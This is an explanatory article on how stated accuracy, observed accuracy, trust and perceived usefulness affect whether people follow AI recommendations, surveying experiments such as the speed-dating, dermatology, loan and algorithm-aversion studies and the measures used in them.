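# How perceived accuracy, trust and usefulness shape whether people follow AI recommendations

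## What following a recommendation means and how it is measured

Reliance on AI advice means letting an AI system's recommendation determine or change one's own decision. It arises wherever a person makes a decision after seeing a system's recommendation, such as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis on the screen, a bank clerk sees a risk score beside a loan application, or a shopper asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy. Because the person makes the final decision, the result depends on which recommendations they accept as well as on the system's accuracy. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study why people follow some recommendations and reject others, and whether they follow the right ones.

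Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge photographs of skin lesions in 24 cases. In each case, the dermatologist set a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI system's rating on the same scale, and could then move the slider or leave it alone. For example, a dermatologist might choose 70 and then see an AI rating of 83. The researchers told participants at the start that the system was 80% accurate, and fixed its answers so that it was right in 19 of the 24 cases.

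Accuracy, believed accuracy, trust and reliance are easily confused. Accuracy is the share of the system's answers that are correct, here 19 of 24. Believed accuracy is the share that a user thinks are correct, which may be quite different. It can draw on stated accuracy, the figure the user is given (here 80%), and on observed accuracy, the share of correct answers that users see while working with the system. These dermatologists had almost no observed accuracy to go on, because they learned only at the end which of the system's answers had been wrong. Trust is an attitude, the user's sense that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Küper and colleagues measured it with five statements such as "I believe in the system". Reliance is what users do, measured here by how the dermatologists moved the slider.

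Trust and following advice do not always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is best. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also conclude that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Trust scores therefore only partly predict whether people follow advice. They accounted for 5.8% of the variation in reliance among the dermatologists, and a similar questionnaire accounted for 18.1% in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

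### Where the concepts come from

Much of the vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In 2004 Lee and See described cases of both in *Trust in automation*. Pilots failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

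Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treated this attitude as one step in a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs give rise to an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A belief about accuracy therefore comes early in the sequence, trust comes later, and reliance comes last. Any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

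Trust calibration is the match between how far users trust a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust means trusting the system beyond what it can do, and distrust means trusting it less than its abilities justify. Resolution is how much a user's trust changes with the system's abilities. A user whose trust barely changes between a poor system and a good one has low resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

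A competing definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention and so one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two most cited definitions, connects them by describing how a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk to arrive at trust as an intention. Two studies can therefore both report "trust" but measure different stages of the same process.

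The experimental method came from psychologists who study advice between people. In their judge-advisor design, one participant, the judge, answers a question, receives an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. The same procedure works when the adviser is a machine, and researchers still use it. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine an algorithm with human oversight.

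Perceived usefulness, a user's belief that a system improves their results or saves them effort, comes from research on technology acceptance, which studies why people take up software. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found in two studies that usefulness correlated more strongly with use of a system than ease of use did. Use is broader than reliance, though, since someone may open a chatbot twenty times a day for ideas and still reject most of what it recommends.

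### The two-step experiment

Schemmer and colleagues ran a typical version with 200 people, who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant worked through 16 more without any. For each review the participant

1. read the text alone, judged it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence;
2. saw the AI's verdict, which for half of the participants came with an explanation that highlighted the influential words;
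3. kept or changed the answer, and rated their confidence again.

Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment, and they filled out a trust questionnaire at the end. The AI's normal accuracy was 86%, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them, so everyone received plenty of wrong advice.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice helps researchers detect reliance. If a person sees the verdict "fake" and then answers "fake", the AI may have caused that answer, or the person may have thought so anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes from its reliance outcomes all cases where the first answer already matches the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same restriction, defining reliance as the probability that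 a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. Collecting a first answer is now close to standard, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Two-step experiments, in which people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, may understate how far people follow AI recommendations outside the laboratory. Guo and colleagues count it as an advantage that answering first keeps people from anchoring on the AI alone. But many people probably do anchor on the AI alone in everyday use, where they often see its answer first, as users of search summaries and pre-filled forms usually do.

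### From agreement to appropriate reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the system's answer.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which records how far the estimate moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

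If the dermatologist moves the slider from 70 to 75 after seeing the AI's 83, the weight of advice is 5/13, or about 0.38. A value of 0 means no movement, 1 means full adoption, and a negative value means the person moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and when the two are close, small movements change it a lot. A doctor who started at 81 would reach 1 by moving the slider two points.

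None of these figures depends on whether the advice was any good. Overreliance is following recommendations that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting recommendations that are right and would have corrected one's own error. To capture both, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer;
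- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the original answer.

Suppose a user works through 20 yes/no tasks and first disagrees with the AI on 8. The AI is right on 5 of these, and the user switches to its answer on 2. The AI is wrong on the other 3, and the user switches on 1. The switch fraction is 3/8. The user agreed with the AI on 12 tasks from the start and on 3 more after switching, so the agreement fraction is 15/20. Relative AI reliance is 2/5, because the user switched on 2 of the 5 disagreements where the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is 2/3, because the user kept their own answer on 2 of the 3 where the AI was wrong.

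Now let two other users also switch three times, but on different tasks:

| Switches when the AI was right (of 5) | Switches when the AI was wrong (of 3) | Switch fraction | Agreement fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final answers on the 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 15/20 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/8 | 15/20 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/8 | 15/20 | 0/5 | 0/3 | 0 |

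Switching and agreement are identical in all three rows, but one user gets six of the disputed tasks right and another gets none. These users differ in discrimination, the ability to tell the system's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject recommendations regardless of their quality. Signal detection theory offers formal ways to separate discrimination from response bias.

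Even the paired measures are misleading when read separately. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign that people recognised wrong advice to a high degree. But these participants gave up 28% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and they switched in about 30% of cases when it was right. They seldom switched, and the quality of the advice made hardly any difference to how often they did.

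The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%) when they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%) when they were right and the AI was wrong. Measured by weight of advice, however, they moved slightly more towards correct advice than towards wrong advice. Weight of advice also counts small shifts that leave the verdict unchanged, and cases in which the doctor and the AI leaned the same way from the start. The switching rates don't establish that doctors prefer bad advice, because the images that only the doctor got wrong are different from those that only the AI got wrong, and doctors may have felt more sure about one set than the other.

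A recent experiment shows why reliance should be measured separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations did not make people better at catching errors, and the paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as evidence that they did.

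### Disagreement over what to count

Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by how each defines appropriate reliance. Ten compare only the AI's advice with the final answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Under this view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has overrelied. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. The remaining two include all eight combinations of right or wrong initial answer, AI advice and final answer, and label each as beneficial or detrimental. Küper and colleagues published their counts for all eight, so the two main views can be applied to the same doctors.

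| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Disagreements only | Cases among dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | 543 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | 3 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance | 1,245 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate | 139 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance | 82 |
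| right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate | 487 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | 6 |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | 2,847 |

On the traditional view, the dermatologists overrelied in 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong (625 of 1,115) and underrelied in 30% of the cases where it was right (1,251 of 4,237). If only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed are counted, overreliance drops to 14% and underreliance rises to 90%. The same slider responses can therefore make the doctors look too trusting or too resistant to advice, depending on the measure. Küper and colleagues scored undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, which inflates some of these counts under either view. The narrower count is clearly better for judging whether advice changes decisions, because in the 543 cases where doctor and AI shared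 an error from the start, nobody can say that the AI caused it. The traditional count still shows how many final answers were wrong.

Guo and colleagues object to both because users cannot know at the time whether a recommendation is correct, and following a very accurate adviser is sensible even when it errs. They argue that the usual definition mixes up false beliefs about how likely the AI is to be right with poor choices given what the person can see. Accuracy figures might correct the false beliefs, while stronger incentives or a better display might improve the choices. They therefore compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A user overrelies by following the AI more often than this ideal, and underrelies by following it less often.

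Their method then divides the lost payoff into the loss from switching too rarely and the loss from switching on the wrong tasks. In the worked example, the AI alone would score 5 on the 8 disputed tasks, the user alone would score 3, and the user with advice scored 4. Suppose an ideal reasoner could use the information on the screen to pick the right side every time and score 8. With only three switches allowed, the ideal reasoner would score 6. The user therefore lost 2 points (8 − 6) by switching too rarely and another 2 (6 − 4) by switching on the wrong tasks.

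If nothing on the screen separated good advice from bad, the best policy would be to accept all eight recommendations and score 5. A user who did this would have a relative self-reliance of zero through no fault of their own. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for random errors that nobody could detect, and they do not treat perfect scores on their two measures as a realistic target. They consider reliance appropriate when joint performance, the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with the system's advice, exceeds what the person and the AI each achieve alone. Their hotel-review participants did not reach this threshold, and neither did the dermatologists, who finished at 65% with an adviser that was right 79% of the time.

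### Trust measured by behaviour, and questions without an answer key

Raees and Papangelis want researchers to distinguish trust from reliance, since a high trust score does not ensure that a person accepts the right recommendations. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) write that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. Researchers have used the number of times a user follows the AI's predictions as evidence for both.

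The objection holds for studies that infer trust from behaviour. If following a recommendation counts as trust, "trust predicts following" is true by definition and explains nothing. The objection is weaker against experiments like those of Schemmer and Küper, which measure trust with a questionnaire and record reliance separately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of short questionnaires for this purpose, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted the intention to rely on it.

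Benk and Sokol's second, more fundamental objection is that every measure of over- and underreliance requires knowing which answer was correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork who asks an AI tool which path is shorter and gets the right answer. The hiker takes that path, which has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The advice was accurate and the hiker relied on it, but this doesn't show whether the decision was good, because the length of the path was only one of the things that mattered. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, where the options and outcomes are known, but reject it as a general standard. They also fault the framework of Guo and colleagues for working only once someone has defined the problem.

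Chatbots make this more pressing because people ask them personal and moral questions that, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, may have no single correct answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes also recording whether people who consult chatbots for information click on the sources, whether they ask follow-up questions, and how confident they are in their final answer. These records show how much checking a person did, but not whether the advice was correct. When someone asks a chatbot whether to change jobs, a researcher can measure how much the advice changed their opinion, but has no basis for scoring that change as overreliance or underreliance.

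## The accuracy users are told and the accuracy they see

A system's stated accuracy is often the only evidence new users have of how good it is. They can observe its accuracy only after using it for a while, and the stated and observed accuracy can differ widely. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments on how much each affects whether people follow a system's recommendations.

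### The speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. The data came from real speed daters who had recorded whether they wanted to see each date again, so every prediction had a right answer. Participants read basic facts about both people, how much the speed dater valued six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how the speed dater had rated their date on each one. They predicted yes or no, saw the prediction of a machine learning model (a program that had learned from past cases), and could then change their answer.

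Experiment 1 had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The figure appeared in the instructions and beside every prediction. All participants saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure. The figures were true because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 other speed daters but made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

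Participants never learned whether any single answer was right. But after the first 20 dates, one feedback screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. They then worked through the other 20.

Before getting feedback, people followed the model more often if they had been told its accuracy was high. They still did after feedback, but the effect was much smaller. Yin and colleagues measured the effect with eta squared, the share of the variation in a measure that is associated with which group people were in. It would be 0 if every group had the same average, and 1 if the groups differed but everyone within a group behaved identically.

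| Measure | Eta squared before feedback | Eta squared after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Self-reported trust, from 1 to 10 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The stated accuracy therefore accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching during the first half, before feedback, and 1.4% during the second. All six effects were larger than chance would plausibly produce. But even in the first half, about 94% of the variation came from other sources, such as differences in how readily people take advice.

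In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who were told the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people who were given no figure. Nearly all the clear differences were between these three groups and the two that were told 90% or 95%. Participants given no figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time and switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements. Among those told 90% or 95%, agreement was only slightly higher, at about 80%.

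Yin and colleagues also varied the money at stake. Everyone received $1.50, and some participants could earn another 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4. The bonus made no detectable difference to how often people followed the model, before or after feedback. The researchers caution that much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's life-or-death decision, might affect how often people do so.

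The switch fraction also can't show whether a bonus helps people choose which advice to accept. Some newer evidence suggests that it does. In one study from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 876 people, AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points without stakes and by about 13 points with them. Stakes made no detectable difference to how strongly the advice discouraged people from withholding an answer.

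### When observed accuracy is very low or very high

Experiment 1 kept observed accuracy at 80%, so it could not show whether the stated accuracy would still matter if the model performed much worse or much better. In Experiment 2, the researchers told 757 new participants at the start that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the feedback screen later showed either 55% or 100%.

Before feedback, the higher stated accuracy led to more switching, as in Experiment 1. Among people who then learned that the model had got everything right, those told 90% still switched more often than those told 60%. Among people who learned that it had got only 55% right, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference to switching (p = 0.515).

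Experiment 3 had 1,042 participants and combined two levels of stated accuracy (50% and 90%) with three levels of observed accuracy (55%, 80% and 100%). In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. This allowed a direct test of observed accuracy, which was not possible in Experiment 2 because its two conditions used different dates. Observed accuracy clearly changed how often people switched, whichever stated figure they had heard. The stated figure still had a substantial effect at all three levels of observed accuracy.

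The results of the two experiments therefore seem to conflict on what happens after a poor performance. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because the stated figures were 30 points apart in Experiment 2 and 40 points apart in Experiment 3, and a wider gap produces a larger effect, which is easier to detect. Both experiments averaged fewer than 200 people per group, so Experiment 2 could easily have missed a small effect.

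Two other differences could have contributed. A coin toss gets 50% of yes/no questions right, so people who heard that figure had reason to think the model was worthless, while a 60% model is at least slightly informative. The low-accuracy model in Experiment 2 also stayed at 55% accuracy in the second half, whereas the predictions in Experiment 3 improved to 80%, so participants who could recognise some bad predictions had more reason to disregard a high stated figure in Experiment 2. The data can't separate these explanations, but they give no reason to think that poor performance makes people forget the stated figure altogether.

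### What people compare when they see feedback

In Experiment 1, participants in every group agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen than before it. This included people who had heard 95% and then saw 80%, for whom the feedback was bad news about the model. Yin and colleagues considered three rules that people might use to update their trust:

- **Observed against stated:** trust the model more if its observed accuracy is higher than its stated accuracy, and less otherwise.
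- **Own against stated:** trust the model more if its stated accuracy is higher than one's own accuracy, and less otherwise.
- **Own against observed:** trust the model more if its observed accuracy is higher than one's own accuracy, and less otherwise.

The rules often predict the same thing, so the informative participants are those for whom they differ. The table shows three examples.

| Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Own accuracy | Observed against stated predicts | Own against stated predicts | Own against observed predicts | What people in this position did |
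|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 60% | less trust | more trust | more trust | followed the model more |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | more trust | less trust | more trust | followed the model more |
| 90% | 55% | 50% | less trust | more trust | more trust | showed no clear change |

The first row is evidence against the idea that people compare the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy. The second row covers people who were more accurate than the stated figure but less accurate than the model's observed accuracy. Among those told 60%, there were 146 such people, and their switch fraction rose after feedback by 0.15 without a bonus and 0.11 with one. This is evidence against the idea that people compare their own accuracy with the stated figure. Another 30 people, who were told 70%, also switched more after feedback, but they were too few for a firm result. Only the idea that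 people compare their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy fits both rows.

The participants in the third row are the exception. They had done worse than the model, so under the surviving rule they should have followed it more. Their agreement fraction rose slightly, while their switch fraction and self-reported trust fell slightly, but all three changes could be due to chance. People do seem to notice when a model is far less accurate than advertised, and their disappointment may offset the effect of learning that it still did better than they did.

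This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiments. Everyone saw the feedback screen, so there was no comparison group to show how much following would have changed without it, and growing familiarity or fatigue could explain part of the rise. The screen also showed people their own mistakes alongside the model's. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants in Experiment 1 had done at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone saw that the model was the better predictor. Learning about their own mistakes may have mattered as much as learning about the model's.

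### Why a test score may not hold in use

Developers usually calculate accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they set aside while training the system. The result is a fair estimate of how the system will do on new cases only if those cases resemble the held-out examples. Yin and colleagues point out that the new cases may look very different.

A system's accuracy can drop sharply just because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system for judging skin lesions is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the test cases are easy, its test accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If a specialist clinic receives mostly cases that other doctors could not settle, and only 30% are easy, the system's accuracy there is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The developer's figure of 88% would be correct for the test cases, but the clinic's doctors would be wrong to rely on it for their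 own patients.

With chatbots, accuracy in use also depends on what people type and how they interpret the reply, which a score on neatly written exam questions would not measure. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Some participants used a chatbot and others used any source they liked. The chatbots, which newer models have since overtaken, gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement.

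### What a user should conclude from a stated figure and 20 cases

Suppose a user hears that a system is 90% accurate and then sees 20 of its answers, of which 11 are right. What the user should now believe depends on how much the stated figure reveals about the user's own cases. One way to express this is to treat the figure as a number of cases that the user has already seen. If it is worth 20 cases, the user starts with 18 right answers out of 20. Adding 11 out of 20 gives 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. In general,

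believed accuracy = (w × stated accuracy + right answers seen) / (w + answers seen)

where w is the number of cases that the stated figure is worth. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and statisticians call this version the Beta-Binomial model.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use the same model as a benchmark for how people revise their beliefs about an AI assistant. They work out w, the number of cases a person's current belief is worth, by asking what the person would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who thinks the assistant is 80% accurate, and would move to 82% after a right answer and 72% after a wrong one, has a w of nine. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only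 about half as far as they should have under the model.

The table applies the formula to the stated and observed figures from Experiment 2, and to the 80% from Experiment 1.

| Stated accuracy | Cases it is worth (w) | Belief after 11 of 20 right | Belief after 16 of 20 right | Belief after 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 88.7% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 20 | 72.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
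| 60% | 500 | 59.8% | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Yin and colleagues tested their models on 500 speed daters. A user who was sure the new cases were of the same kind could give the stated accuracy a weight of 500 and should hardly react to 20 more cases. A user who suspected the test cases were different should give it much less weight. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, which depends on facts that developers know and users usually don't, such as where the test data came from. Yin and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the data alongside the model.

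Twenty cases are also weak evidence of a system's accuracy. A system that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five. Users who see such a run may reject a good system because of bad luck, which Yin and colleagues warn against.

For any fixed weight, the formula predicts that feedback shrinks the gap between people told 60% and people told 90% by the same amount, whatever the model's observed accuracy. With a weight of 20, the gap falls from 30 points to 15 in every column. In Experiment 2, however, the stated accuracy still affected behaviour after the model performed perfectly but had no detectable effect after it performed poorly.

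A user who doubts whether the test result applies would come closer to this pattern. Suppose the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the stated 90% accuracy holds, and a 20% chance that conditions have changed so much that the system is right only 60% of the time. After 16 right answers out of 20, the user should be 91% sure that the stated figure holds. After 11 right answers, the user should be only about 0.1% sure, because a system with 90% accuracy would almost never do so badly. Users can therefore keep believing a high stated figure when results are slightly disappointing, yet stop believing it when results are much worse than stated.

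A system with 60% accuracy would get 20 out of 20 right less than once in 20,000 attempts, so people who heard 60% and then saw a perfect performance had good reason to discard the stated figure. They still followed the model less than people who had heard 90%. People may hold on to a low figure longer than the evidence warrants, but the experiment recorded how often they followed the model, not what they believed about its accuracy.

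To decide whether to switch, the user also needs an estimate of their own accuracy. If the user is right with probability p, the system is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then on a yes/no question where they disagree

chance that the system is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

For a user who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. The result is above 50% whenever q is greater than p. Someone with no other way of telling good advice from bad is therefore right to compare the system's accuracy with their own, as participants seem to have done after feedback. A participant with 60% accuracy in Experiment 1 would have done best to switch in almost every disagreement, keeping their own answer only when they had a particular reason to be sure of it, but participants switched in only about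 30% of disagreements.

### Whether people understand the percentage

Stated accuracy may have so little effect because people don't grasp what a percentage implies. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people, who decided whether to approve or reject loan applications based on details such as income, credit history and the size of the loan. Participants made a decision, saw the AI system's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. Another was also told that the system was 75% accurate. The third saw this figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French trains. The system was right on 7 of the 10 applications, and participants earned a bonus for each correct decision.

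Neither the figure nor the analogies detectably changed the switch fraction, the agreement fraction or the measures of appropriate reliance. Final accuracy was 54% with no figure, 55% with the figure alone and 48% with an analogy. The analogy group did significantly worse than the other two, which were indistinguishable. All three groups would have reached 70% by accepting every recommendation.

The analogies seem to have helped some people understand the figure. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the system at 3.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 among those who hardly knew it. But this comparison was only within the analogy group, and people who know a lot about weather forecasts may differ in other ways from people who don't. Average self-reported understanding did not differ detectably across the three groups. He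 and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the percentage correctly. In written comments, 14 of the 57 people who disliked their analogy said the percentage was already clear enough.

In a follow-up, 248 people each worked with all three analogies. They were far less familiar with French trains than with weather forecasts or the vaccine, but relied on the system about equally with each analogy. This makes it less likely that a poor choice of analogy caused the original result. However, the follow-up can't confirm that analogies are useless or harmful, because everyone in it saw one.

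He and colleagues think that participants followed the system too rarely because they overestimated their own skill at judging loans. They also suggest that the analogies may have made the risk of a wrong recommendation more vivid, leading people to prefer their own, less accurate judgement. The study did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so the overestimation is a conjecture, but it fits well with the speed-dating results. A stated figure describes only the system, while the feedback screen that raised agreement in every group of Experiment 1 also showed people how often they themselves were wrong.

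The choice of 75% probably matters too. In the speed-dating experiment, 60% and 70% had no clear effect either, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found much the same with 76%. The researchers showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants who had developed the assistant, that it was right 76% of the time, how often it was right for each age group, and that it did better than most humans. They told the others nothing about the assistant.

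At the end, participants who had received this information believed on average that the assistant was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% among those who had not, a difference that was not reliable. The information did reduce the average error in individual guesses about the assistant's accuracy from 18.4 to 13.8 percentage points, probably because fewer people made extreme guesses. But the two groups revised their answers in much the same way after a recommendation, and their final accuracy did not differ detectably. Across both groups, people kept their original answer in 78.6% of cases. Their answers improved from 61.8% to 66.2% correct, while the assistant was right 76.3% of the time.

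These beliefs may explain why middling accuracy figures have so little effect. If people who are told nothing about accuracy already assume that a system is right about two times in three, then 70% or 75% is close to what they expect, and only a figure around 90% gives them much reason to change their behaviour. Kovach and colleagues used a different task from the other two studies, so the default assumption may differ between them. But the explanation accounts for the step in the speed-dating results without assuming that people misunderstand percentages.

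### Chatbots and language models

All of these systems gave short predictions on a single kind of task. A chatbot built on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text, can answer almost any question and argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of how such models persuade people had not systematically varied either stated or observed accuracy. Its experiments varied how often a chatbot gave accurate advice, and people came to rely more on accurate chatbots than on inaccurate ones only when they received feedback after each answer. These experiments extend the work on observed accuracy to conversation, but they do not show whether a stated percentage would change how readily people accept a chatbot's arguments.

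A single percentage is also hard to interpret for a system with many uses. Biswas and colleagues simulated an assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Its average accuracy was 60%. A user who knew only this average would be right about travel planning, but would overestimate the assistant's accuracy on grammar by 30 percentage points and underestimate it on pictures by the same amount.

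Many chatbots display a general warning about mistakes instead of an accuracy figure. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people considered using language models to look up health information. Explaining the risks lowered trust in the models, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, without gaining confidence in these decisions. A general warning can correct too favourable a view of a system, but it does not help users tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

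## How users learn a system's accuracy from experience

To learn a system's accuracy by using it, a user has to see its recommendation, find out the true answer later, and connect the two. Users of a weather app can do this within a day, but users of many other systems can't. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, mention long-term investment, where the outcome isn't known for years, and college admissions, where it may never be known. A college that rejects an applicant can't find out how that applicant would have done there.

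Missing outcomes can also bias what users learn. Suppose a system recommends approving 60 of 100 loan applications and rejecting 40, and a bank follows every recommendation. Of the 60 borrowers, 54 repay, and 20 of the 40 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The system is right in 74 of the 100 cases, but the bank sees outcomes only for the loans it made, where the system is right 90% of the time.

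Even when users see an outcome, they may learn little from it about the advice. As Jones and colleagues point out, the result of a job application depends on many things, so a rejection doesn't show that a chatbot's suggestions were bad. In experiments, researchers remove these difficulties by telling participants the right answers, either after every case or in one summary, like the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments.

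### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies on what people do after seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In Study 1, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. The task was to forecast the percentile rank of real past students among their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

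People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. The same happened in the three other studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, including two in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, the model did better for 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts. Even these people tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could be due to chance. This choice cost them money. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

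Confidence ratings suggest why. People in Study 1 who hadn't seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen their own mistakes. Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since it missed by 23 percentiles on average and many people may have expected better. But participants' own forecasts missed by 27, so they should have applied the same standard to themselves.

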